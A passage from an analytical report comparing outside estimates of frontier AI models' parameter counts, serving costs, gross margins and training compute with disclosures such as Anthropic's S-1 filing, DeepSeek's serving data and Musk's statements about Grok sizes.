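The size of the KV cache is just as uncertain. Nesov uses a multiplier of 0.2, but among open-weight models it ranges from about 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.4 for Llama 3 405B. Across that range, the cost of a million Mythos 5 output tokens would rise from about $1.25 to $25, and the margin would fall from 95 to 83 percent. If conversations averaged 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000, output would cost about $2.50 per million tokens and the margin would be almost 95 percent.

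An error in the model's estimated size has little effect on the estimated margin, because serving cost is already a small part of the price. When a commenter argued that Opus 4.7 was a newly trained model, Nesov recalculated the margin with 400 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and it rose from 83–84 percent to 87–89 percent. But a few points of margin can correspond to a large difference in cost. A company with a margin of 89 percent charges about nine times its cost, while one with a margin of 83 percent charges about six times.

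Nesov's calculation also leaves out the cost of idle chips. If the chips had customers only half the time, the margin on Mythos 5 would fall to 78 percent. The list price also overstates what Anthropic keeps. More than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). On Amazon's service, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, then pays Amazon for the chips and a share of the sale. The size of that share isn't public, but if it were 20 percent, the margin on those sales would fall from 89 to 69 percent.

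### Revenue against computing capacity

An analyst can also estimate the margin without analysing the model, by multiplying the company's estimated computing capacity by the cost per megawatt and comparing the result with revenue. Data centres are hard to hide, so capacity is often easier to estimate than a parameter count.

SemiAnalysis takes this approach in its model of the AI industry. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, May 2026) estimated that Claude brought in about $26 million a year for each megawatt serving it on Amazon Bedrock. At Nesov's long-term price for Trainium 2, a megawatt costs about $9.5 million a year, which would leave 63 percent of that revenue. The article puts Anthropic's gross margin on inference (serving models) in the mid-60s, compared with 38 percent in 2025 and minus 94 percent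 in 2024. The 2024 figure would mean that Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving for every dollar of revenue.

SemiAnalysis made several other claims in 2026, which Nesov collected to check the hardware calculation:

| Date | SemiAnalysis' claim for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| April | Over 70% on inference |
| May | Mid-60s on inference |
| June | Over 80% on Opus 4.8 sold through the API |
| July | Over 85% on the API |

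These figures probably measure different things, since as a single series they would mean that Anthropic's margin fell and then jumped by 20 points in two months. Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, so a margin on all inference should be lower than one on API sales alone. The 80 and 85 percent figures are the ones to compare with Nesov's 83 to 89 percent, and they agree well.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nesov suspects that SemiAnalysis sometimes assumes all of Anthropic's potential serving capacity is serving customers. If some of it is used for other work, the claimed margins would be lower bounds. Both methods also depend on the price of renting a chip, and would overstate the margin if Anthropic paid more than the usual long-term price.

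Nesov also works backwards from margin to capacity. If Anthropic spends 11 to 17 percent of its $50 to $70 billion in annualised revenue on serving, its serving bill is $5.5 to $12 billion a year. At $9.5 to $13 billion per gigawatt, that pays for roughly 0.5 to 1 gigawatt of chips. Nesov guesses that Anthropic uses about as much again for research and training. Together these give an estimate of its total computing bill, which can be checked against the company's accounts.

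### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic made those accounts public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before listing its shares, and in an amendment a week later. Their main cost is "compute and infrastructure", which covers both training and serving. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the third-quarter and nine-month totals, and the ratio of revenue to computing cost in the second quarter. The rest of the computing column below is calculated from those figures.

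| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue left after all computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 28% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% | −$0.6 billion |

The fourth column is therefore a lower bound on gross margin. Serving paying customers can't have cost more than all of Anthropic's computing, so at least 52 percent of second-quarter revenue was left after serving them. The bound would be lower only if Anthropic booked some of its serving costs, such as payments to cloud companies, under another heading.

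Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used computing data to estimate that Anthropic's gross margin for that quarter was about 44 percent. This was probably too low, because even if Anthropic had done no training, a 44 percent margin would have required other costs of revenue of at least 8 percent of sales.

Margins of 65 and 85 percent both remain possible. At 85 percent, serving would have cost $1.7 billion in the second quarter, leaving $3.8 billion of the computing bill for training, research and free users. At 65 percent, it would have cost $4 billion and left $1.5 billion. Only a breakdown of the computing bill could show which estimate is closer. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic did not report how many tokens it processed, what each one cost or how much of its contracted capacity was in use. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require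 such figures, as it already requires oil producers to report the average cost of a barrel.

Nesov's guess about total computing was less accurate. Third-quarter revenue ran at $68 billion a year, near the top of the range Nesov assumed. At margins of 83 to 89 percent, serving would have cost $7.5 to $11.5 billion a year, and an equal amount for training would have made the total $15 to $23 billion. Anthropic was actually spending $39 billion a year. Either the margins were lower than Nesov thought or everything other than serving took two and a half to four times as much computing as serving did.

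Part of the extra spending came from expensive chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming its third-quarter loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long-term ones. If the short-term chips cost three times the long-term price, the same capacity on long-term contracts would have cost about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would have had 61 percent of its revenue left after paying for computing instead of 42 percent. Price cuts explain much less of the drop. Anthropic estimated that they lowered revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, according to Sacra, which would reduce the margin by about two percentage points.

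Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes its costs hard to adjust. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that leases its planes and must pay for them even when seats are empty. Serving one more request costs almost nothing when chips are idle, but may cost three times the usual rate when they are fully used. Bottom-up estimates like Nesov's use one price for a chip-hour, so at best they describe an average quarter.

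A change in Anthropic's margin in 2027 could come from its accounting instead of the cost of a token, which will make future comparisons harder. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and will spread the cost of that equipment over time.

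### Forecasts of Anthropic's profits

The accounts can also be used to check forecasts of the company's overall results. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected figures that had leaked before the filing. They put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, and the actual figure was $4.7 billion. For the second quarter, they projected revenue of $10.9 billion and operating profit of $559 million, and the actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million. Revenue was within 6 percent both times, but the profit projection was much too low. Profit is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in revenue can cause a large error in profit.

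In July 2026 SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of over $1 billion, but Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. That loss included a $2 billion non-cash donation charge, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The forecast was therefore better than the reported loss suggests, at least as a guide to the cost of running the business.

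Anthropic's net loss is even less useful, because $94 billion of the $104 billion loss for the first nine months of 2026 arose when the company's rising valuation increased the value of shares it owed to investors. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### DeepSeek's disclosure

The most detailed cost figures from any developer came from DeepSeek, which published a day of its serving data in March 2025. Over 24 hours at the end of February, it served DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning model R1 on an average of 226.75 servers. Each had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day.

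During that day, the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek calculated what it would have earned by charging R1's list prices for all of them:

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
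| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The total of $562,027 is 6.5 times the cost. DeepSeek divided the profit by the cost and reported a profit margin of 545 percent. Dividing by revenue, as companies normally do, gives 84.5 percent.

DeepSeek explained that its real margin was far lower because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. At V3's prices of $0.07, $0.27 and $1.10, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, for a margin of 69 percent. If customers had paid for only half of those tokens, the margin would have been 38 percent. None of these figures is a company gross margin, and the 84.5 percent isn't an API gross margin either, since it counts revenue that DeepSeek never received.

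The disclosure is more useful as a test of the hardware calculation, because outsiders know DeepSeek's parameter count and its chips. Nesov's method, applied to that day, gives about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for the 266 billion new input tokens, or 4,600 chip-hours at 60 percent of an H800's rated speed. For output, DeepSeek reported an average context of about 5,000 tokens, which takes up 0.35 gigabytes of KV cache. Doubling this to include a share of the parameters, and assuming one token per pass, gives about 14,000 chip-hours.

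The method therefore predicts fewer than 19,000 chip-hours, but DeepSeek used 43,500, about 2.3 times as many. The method leaves out attention arithmetic, communication between chips and spare capacity, all of which add chip-hours.

Applying the same correction to Nesov's other estimates would lower the margin to about 73 to 75 percent for Mythos 5 and 60 to 64 percent for Opus 4.8. The correction may not carry over exactly, because DeepSeek's conversations were a hundredth as long as Nesov assumes Claude's are, and Anthropic's software in 2026 was probably better than DeepSeek's in early 2025. But the test suggests that a margin estimated from hardware specifications alone is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

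### Listed Chinese developers

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses break down gross margin by line of business, unlike Anthropic's quarterly computing figures.

MiniMax reported a gross margin of about 23 percent for the first nine months of 2025. Its API business had a margin of about 69 percent, while its consumer apps, which bring in most of its revenue, had a margin of only about 5 percent. The company's overall margin was therefore much lower than the margin on its API.

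By contrast, Zhipu's overall gross margin was about 50 percent in the first half of 2025, but the margin on its cloud service, which includes its API, was almost exactly zero. The profit came from installing models on customers' own machines, at a margin of about 59 percent. Those customers supply the chips, so Zhipu has almost no serving costs in that business, and its margin there can't be used to estimate the cost of serving a token.

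These results limit what anyone can conclude from a single company. In the same year and the same market, one developer kept more than two thirds of its API revenue and another kept none. Both were also much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, with revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, so they had less traffic to fill large batches.

### Do AI companies lose money on serving?

Critics of the industry argue that AI companies sell tokens below cost and cover the difference with investors' money. If they were right, prices would have to rise when the money ran out, and estimates of model size based on price would be too low.

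They have some good evidence. SemiAnalysis' figure of minus 94 percent means Anthropic lost heavily on serving in 2024. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that in early 2025 the company took in only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter of 2026 was its only profitable quarter in the last seven. OpenAI's loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue, and Zhipu made nothing on its cloud service.

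For Anthropic in 2026, though, the accounts rule out a general loss on paid usage. Over nine months it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $26.3 billion from customers who pay by usage, plus $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Even if all of that spending had gone to serving the usage-based customers, with none for training, subscribers or free users, 28 percent of their payments would have been left over. Payments to cloud companies could reduce that surplus if Anthropic records them elsewhere, but they would have to exceed $7 billion to remove it.

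Some customers may still cost more to serve than they pay. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who runs coding agents all day uses far more computing than one who asks a few questions, and an average margin doesn't show that difference. OpenAI also has many more free users than Anthropic, so Anthropic's accounts are poor evidence about OpenAI's company-wide gross margin.

The harder disagreement is over whether to count training costs. Critics reply that a model sells well for only a few months before a better one replaces it, so training the next model is as much a cost of staying in business as running the current one. They would therefore judge profitability by operating profit, not by an 85 percent API gross margin. With the training of new models counted as an expense, Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter of 2026 and a loss in two.

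The API gross margin is the right measure for judging whether companies would keep serving today's models if investment dried up, because the training money is already spent. Even a 60 percent margin is ample for that. The operating result is more useful for judging whether prices will have to rise to pay for ever larger models. Anthropic's moved from a profit to a loss within three months as the price of its extra computing went up.

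## How size estimates compare with later disclosures and with each other

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the sizes of their current flagship models, so nobody can check most of the estimates in the earlier sections. The available evidence varies in strength. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters exactly. A company's executives know the true number, but they may round it, leave unclear whether they mean total or active parameters, or want to impress investors. A figure on a chip maker's slide may come from a customer or from news reports. The reliability of a leak depends on its source, who is usually anonymous.

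### GPT-4 and NVIDIA's slides

The usual size estimate for GPT-4 comes from two leaks in the summer of 2023, which OpenAI has not confirmed. In June the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. In July SemiAnalysis gave a total of about 1.8 trillion, with 16 experts, two of which process each token. The designs differ but the totals nearly match, so the two accounts may share a source.

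In March 2024 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, used a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" as an example in a keynote speech. OpenAI is one of NVIDIA's largest customers, so NVIDIA may well have known GPT-4's real size. But the speech came eight months after the SemiAnalysis report, and NVIDIA could have taken the number from there. The example still makes the leaked figure somewhat more credible, since NVIDIA would probably have avoided a number it knew to be badly wrong.

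Li's knowledge test, which doesn't use leaks, only weakly supports the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, whose results Thompson (2026) reprints, Li estimated 666 billion, with a 90 percent range of 223 billion to 2 trillion. The leaked figure is just inside that range.

The same problem arises for GPT-5 with NVIDIA's 2026 slides. The slides in Huang's March keynote reportedly showed a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters and context windows of 128,000 and 400,000 tokens. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that these were GPT-5's limits in ChatGPT and in the API, and took this as strong evidence that GPT-5 has about 2 trillion parameters. Nesov replied that NVIDIA probably still uses a mock-up of the original GPT-4 to design its chips. The commenter objected that the earlier slide had listed 1.8 trillion parameters, though that figure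 rounds to 2 trillion.

The matching context windows are weak evidence. NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) summarises the keynote as largely about inference, reasoning and agents, and a made-up model with typical limits would have illustrated those just as well. The same commenter later estimated GPT-5 at about 2 trillion parameters from the memory of a B200 server. That estimate doesn't independently confirm the slide, because the commenter had already seen it.

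Other estimates of GPT-5's size differ by up to a factor of 20. Some commentators think it shares GPT-4o's base model, which would give it about 200 billion parameters. Nesov's latest guess is 300 to 900 billion, the revised knowledge test gives 2 trillion, Thompson gives 3 trillion and the first version of the test gave 4.1 trillion.

### The sizes in a Microsoft paper

Another set of numbers comes from a paper about medical records. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested whether language models could find errors in clinical notes, and listed approximate sizes for the models:

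| Model | Size given in *MEDEC* |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |
| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 billion |

The paper states that its model sizes were "mined from public articles only" and that its authors cannot vouch for them. The sources include Thompson's page on o1, a newsletter and several technology blogs. The list is easy to mistake for a leak because three of the seven authors work at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models.

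The numbers also look second-hand. The figure for GPT-4 is Hotz's estimate of eight times 220 billion parameters. The 175 billion given for both ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is GPT-3's published size, which someone may have reused for lack of anything better. Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published the same month, was 400 billion.

Microsoft researchers had already had this problem with a paper on a code-writing model called CodeFusion, which in October 2023 gave ChatGPT's size as 20 billion parameters. They withdrew the paper and explained that they had taken the number from a Forbes article. Two papers with Microsoft authors, 14 months apart, gave sizes for ChatGPT that differed by a factor of almost nine.

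*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) omits the warning in *MEDEC*, although it uses the same medical data and the two papers share an author. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 175 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini at about 8 billion, without a caveat. It notes that Google has not disclosed the size of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a reader could easily conclude that the other companies had disclosed theirs. It also gives 8 billion for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not released when *MEDEC* appeared. Ahmed and colleagues may have confused it with GPT-4o mini.

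Other people then build on these numbers. One forum commenter started from 175 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and estimated 1 to 3 trillion for Opus 4. The speed method gives the same range for Opus 4.6, but the match isn't evidence for that range, because the commenter's starting point was probably the size of GPT-3.

### How 200 billion became the size of GPT-4o

Erdil, *MEDEC* and Thompson all put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters. At most two of the three estimates are original, because *MEDEC* took its figure from public articles, and Thompson's site was among its sources.

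Those two estimates are not fully independent either. Erdil sized GPT-4o at an eighth of GPT-4, so that estimate depends on the leaked GPT-4 design. That design has roughly eight times as many total parameters as active ones, so a model with the same ratio and 200 billion total parameters would have about 25 billion active. If speed and price mostly reflect active parameters, and GPT-4o is as sparse as DeepSeek V3, the same evidence would imply about 450 billion in total. Thompson uses prices, benchmark scores and hardware, but also gives weight to rumours and news reports, which may include the same leak.

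Thompson then cites Erdil as a "useful external check" on a 200-billion-parameter estimate for o1, but Erdil's sentence was about GPT-4o. The two models may well share a base model, in which case the mix-up does little harm, but Erdil's article doesn't provide evidence that they do. The mix-up matters more because Thompson gives a figure a higher confidence grade when more independent signals agree on it. If some of those signals were derived from others, the grade rises without any new evidence.

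The methods that test a model's memory are a better check because they were calibrated on open-weight models. A size of 200 billion parameters fits both Nikolić's minimum of 111 billion and Li's revised range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, but a size of 400 billion also fits both.

### Checking estimates against Grok

The best available test of size estimates for closed models comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it has released weights for some older models and Musk often states the sizes of newer ones. Grok 2.5, whose weights xAI published in August 2025, has 268 billion total parameters, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. Musk confirmed in February 2026 that Grok 3 would follow, as TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported, but xAI doesn't appear to have released it, so estimates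 for models after Grok 2.5 can only be checked against Musk's statements.

At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* describes as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In spring 2026 he said that Grok 4.20 had 500 billion parameters. That figure is consistent with xAI's description of its next base model, V9-Medium. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that V9-Medium has 1.5 trillion parameters and is about three times the size of the production model. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that xAI built Grok 4.5 on V9.

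Musk had an obvious reason to give investors a large number for Grok 5. But he also said Grok 4.20 was a sixth the size of Grok 4, which isn't an impressive claim, so his figures are probably roughly right.

The table compares them with outside estimates. "First probe" means the first version of Li's knowledge test, and "reanalysis" means Benjamin and Lawrence's correction of it.

| Model and stated size | Outside estimate | Made before the statement? | Fold error |
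|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, 3 trillion | Thompson: 3 trillion | Yes | 1× |
| Grok 3, 3 trillion | First probe: 2.1 trillion | No | 1.4× too low |
| Grok 4, 3 trillion | Thompson: 3 trillion | Yes | 1× |
| Grok 4, 3 trillion | Nesov: 1 to 2 trillion | Yes | 1.5× to 3× too low |
| Grok 4, 3 trillion | First probe: 3.2 trillion | No | 1.1× too high |
| Grok 4.20, 0.5 trillion | First probe, reasoning on: 0.54 trillion | About the same time | 1.1× too high |
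| Grok 4.20, 0.5 trillion | First probe, reasoning off: 0.11 trillion | About the same time | 4.5× too low |
| Grok 4.20, 0.5 trillion | Reanalysis, reasoning on: 0.77 trillion | No | 1.5× too high |

Thompson's two exact matches count as one success, because xAI had said that Grok 4 was an upgrade of Grok 3's base model. Thompson attributes the match to comparing Grok 3's abilities with those of GPT-4-class models and considering the size of xAI's computing cluster. But Thompson also has private contacts at several AI companies, and some entries draw directly on their information. An outsider can't tell whether the method or a tip produced the 3 trillion figure.

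Nesov's estimate is a cleaner test because its reasoning is public and it came first. Nesov expected Grok 4 to run on servers with eight H200s, which together have 1.1 trillion bytes of memory. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 trillion bytes even at FP4, so xAI must have used larger systems or split the model across several servers. DeepSeek V3 was also an exception to the rule that a model should fit its server, but by a much smaller margin.

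The first probe did well on the Grok models with reasoning on, despite its faulty scoring. But it overestimated the size of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of known size, by a factor of three, so a few good results on one company's models are weak evidence that its estimates for another's are accurate. Its estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 also differ by a factor of 1.5, although Musk said both models were the same size.

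Price was a much worse predictor. Grok 4.5 costs $2 for input and $6 for output, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Premoli and colleagues' 2026 formula, which squares the input price, gives 7.4 trillion parameters, almost five times the stated size. Scher's line for the cheapest hosts gives 1.5 trillion, which matches the stated size only by coincidence, because Scher meant the line as an upper limit for dense models and fitted it to prices from about 18 months earlier.

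The Grok results suggest that a good estimate of total parameters is usually within a factor of two or three. That agrees with the tests on open-weight models, where Li's revised method had a median fold error of about 1.5× and a 90 percent range of about 3.2× in each direction. But the Grok results come from one company and at most three base models, and accurate estimators have more reason than others to publicise their record.

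In December 2024, Erdil also gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation of leading models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3, released two months later, has 3 trillion parameters, compared with a leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The forecast can be only partly checked because the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are still unknown.

### Estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8

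Outsiders have applied almost every method to the Opus models that Anthropic released between November 2025 and May 2026. The estimates of total parameters range from under half a trillion to 46 trillion:

| Method | Opus version | Active | Total | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with open models | 4.6 | about 100 billion | 1 to 3 trillion | Google serves Opus the way it serves the open models |
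| Training compute and memory (Nesov) | 4.5 to 4.8 | 650 billion, later 450 billion | 3 trillion | Anthropic designed the model for Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra |
| First probe | 4.6 | – | 5.3 trillion | Negative scores on hard questions count as zero |
| Reanalysis of the first probe | 4.6 | – | 1.4 trillion | Negative scores stay negative |
| Revised probe | 4.6 | – | 1.6 trillion | Wrong answers carry no penalty |
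| Recall of famous books (Nikolić) | 4.6 | – | at least 0.43 trillion | Anthropic's training didn't discourage reciting books |
| Mixed signals (Thompson) | 4.6 | – | about 5 trillion | Undisclosed weighting of each signal |
| Input price | 4.6 | – | 46 trillion | Anthropic's markup is typical of models with known sizes |

The estimates of active parameters differ by a factor of 6.5, mostly because the speed method assumes a sparsity of 10 to 30, while Nesov's figures imply 4.6. At sparsities of 15 to 20, the speed method gives 1.5 to 2 trillion total parameters. With Nesov's later figure of 450 billion active parameters, the estimates differ by a factor of 4.5.

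If Anthropic disclosed the sparsity of any recent Claude model, that would show which estimate is closer. With 3 trillion total parameters, a sparsity of 30 would support the speed method's 100 billion active parameters, and a sparsity of about 5 would support Nesov's 650 billion. The difference matters most for cost estimates. On the same chips, assuming 650 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion makes the estimated cost of processing input 6.5 times higher.

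The gap between 5.3 and 1.6 trillion comes mostly from Li's change to the scoring, and it is wider than the gap between the revised probe's estimate and Nesov's hardware estimate.

For a short time in spring 2026, 5 trillion parameters looked like the best-supported size for Opus. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), an issue of Thompson's newsletter, lists the inputs to Thompson's estimate of about 5 trillion for Opus 4.6: its price, the sizes and prices of similar models, and estimates of Anthropic's chips and users. Musk, who runs a rival company, also guessed about 5 trillion for Opus, but he may have been repeating someone else's estimate. The first version of Li's paper gave 5.3 trillion, which Thompson recorded as a match. Li's revision removed that figure, the only one of the three whose method anyone could check.

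Price alone can easily produce a similar number. For example, Opus 4.8 costs 2.5 times as much as Grok 4.5 for input and about 4.2 times as much for output. If both companies charged the same amount per parameter, Opus would have 3.8 trillion parameters by input price and 6.3 trillion by output price. But Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model" that costs less, so xAI may have accepted a thinner margin to win customers.

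Apart from the price formula and the first probe, the methods that anyone can check give roughly 1 to 3 trillion total parameters. This agreement is more meaningful than the agreement on GPT-4o because the estimates rely on different signals, namely speed, the memory of Amazon's chips and the model's knowledge of obscure facts. But the speed method and the remaining probe both use open-weight models as their reference, so both could be wrong in the same direction if Anthropic's design or training differs greatly from those models.

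### Which comparisons hold up

Rankings within one company are much more reliable than the sizes themselves. Four methods give sizes for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model Anthropic sold alongside it:

| Method | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price | 46 trillion | 17 trillion | 2.7 |
| First probe | 5.3 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 3.0 |
| Reanalysis of the first probe | 1.4 trillion | 0.66 trillion | 2.1 |
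| Recall of famous books | 0.87 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 1.5 |

Estimates of Opus's size differ by a factor of about 50, but every method puts Opus at 1.5 to 3 times the size of Sonnet. A mistaken assumption about markups or scoring affects both models in similar ways, so much of the error cancels out of the ratio. The price ratio is the least reliable of the four, since Anthropic decides what to charge for each tier.

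Rankings between companies are less stable. The first probe estimated that Opus 4.6 was about 30 percent larger than GPT-5, the reanalysis found them nearly equal, and the revised probe estimated that GPT-5 was 25 percent larger. Nesov's guesses put Opus at no less than three times the size of GPT-5. Differences in refusal rates and hardware don't cancel out when comparing models from different companies.

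Claims about changes in size between generations need even more care. The best-known is that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. Prices and speeds support this claim, since OpenAI sold GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's output price and served it faster, but the first probe does not. Its fitted line predicts that a model an eighth of the size would score about 13 percentage points lower, but GPT-4o scored 55.3 percent and GPT-4 scored 54.8 percent. The line puts GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, slightly more than its estimate for GPT-4.

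Erdil's account of why models shrank may explain the conflict. He argues that developers began training smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to serve. A smaller model with longer training may have learned rare facts that a larger one saw too few times to learn. In that case, the probe would understate the size of older models, and price and speed would better indicate how size changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

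The methods disagree about whether the size of Opus changed between versions. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 at the same price as Opus 4.7, so price doesn't help compare their sizes. The first probe gave 3.4 trillion parameters for Opus 4.5, 5.3 trillion for 4.6 and 4.0 trillion for 4.7. With reasoning off, the revised probe's estimate falls by about four fifths from 4.6 to 4.8, a drop that Li attributes to refusals. Nesov assumes that the size stayed the same throughout. The new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 is the strongest evidence of a new model, but it doesn't show whether that model was larger or smaller.

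## From model size to training compute and forecasts

Forecasters want to know a model's size partly because it leads to an estimate of training compute, which they compare across companies and years. In training, each token passes forwards through the model, which takes two FLOPs per active parameter. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more. The compute for pretraining is therefore:

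> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Companies rarely disclose the number of tokens, so forecasters assume a ratio of tokens to active parameters. Nesov used 120 for a model with a sparsity of 8. Applied to Nesov's estimate of 650 billion active parameters for Claude Opus 4.x, this gives:

> 650 billion × 120 = 78 trillion tokens
>
> 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

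At 60 tokens per parameter, the estimate halves to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. An error in size matters more, because size enters the formula twice, directly and through the number of tokens, so doubling the active parameters quadruples the compute. The speed method's estimate of 100 billion active parameters for Opus would give only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 42 times less than Nesov's 650 billion would.

The ratio is also uncertain. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put the best ratio for dense models at about 20 tokens per parameter, while *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI training, uses 240 for very sparse ones. Both figures describe the best use of a fixed training budget, but developers often train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to serve. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model with 17 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens, or about 2,350 per active parameter.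 That is about 20 times Nesov's ratio of 120, which may therefore greatly underestimate the training compute of a model that isn't its company's largest.

Nesov derived the 650 billion size from an assumed 50,000 H100s, so converting it back into compute only recovers that assumption and can't confirm anything about Opus. Testing the assumption required a figure from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic disclosed

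Kaplan, in an article on pretraining loss, and Sam McCandlish, in a post on X, reported on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits the claim to Kaplan, while IT之家 credits it to McCandlish. According to the LessWrong user backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the limit includes post-training, so pretraining alone must have used even less.

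Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4.x was at least three times too high if the claim covers those models. It probably covers some of them, because Opus 4.6 came out two months before the first Mythos model and so is a natural candidate for a model that pushed the frontier.

Anthropic did not name the models its claim applies to, and "most" counts a small Haiku model the same as Mythos 5. The claim also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's chart includes three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. It is also unclear how Anthropic counts a model that continues an older model's training or is trained on a larger model's outputs.

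The disclosure is weak evidence about other companies. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. If so, estimates for OpenAI or Google would be too low if cut by the same factor. Anthropic also had a reason to look efficient, having just listed its shares. But McCandlish conceded that the disclosure would help competitors, and Anthropic supports a lower legal compute threshold that would cover more of its own models.

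### Nesov's revision

Nesov replied the next day, in a comment on backslashN's thread, with new guesses for Opus 4.x. Nesov had previously assumed training in FP8, a one-byte number format. An H100 does about half as many operations per second in BF16, a two-byte format, so if Anthropic used BF16, the same chips running for the same time would have done 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Nesov also halved the assumed number of chips to about 25,000 H100s, which brings the total to roughly 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

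To match that total, Nesov lowered both the size and the token ratio. Neither change is enough on its own:

| Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 650 billion | 60 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 450 billion | 120 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 450 billion | 60 | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

The last row leaves at most about 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for post-training.

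A smaller model would also be cheaper to serve, which would raise Nesov's estimated margin on Opus 4.8 from 83–84 percent to about 86–88 percent. To keep the margin near SemiAnalysis's figure of over 80 percent, Nesov assumed that the chips reach only about 40 percent of their rated performance in serving, instead of 60 to 70 percent. That lowers the margin to about 76 to 80 percent.

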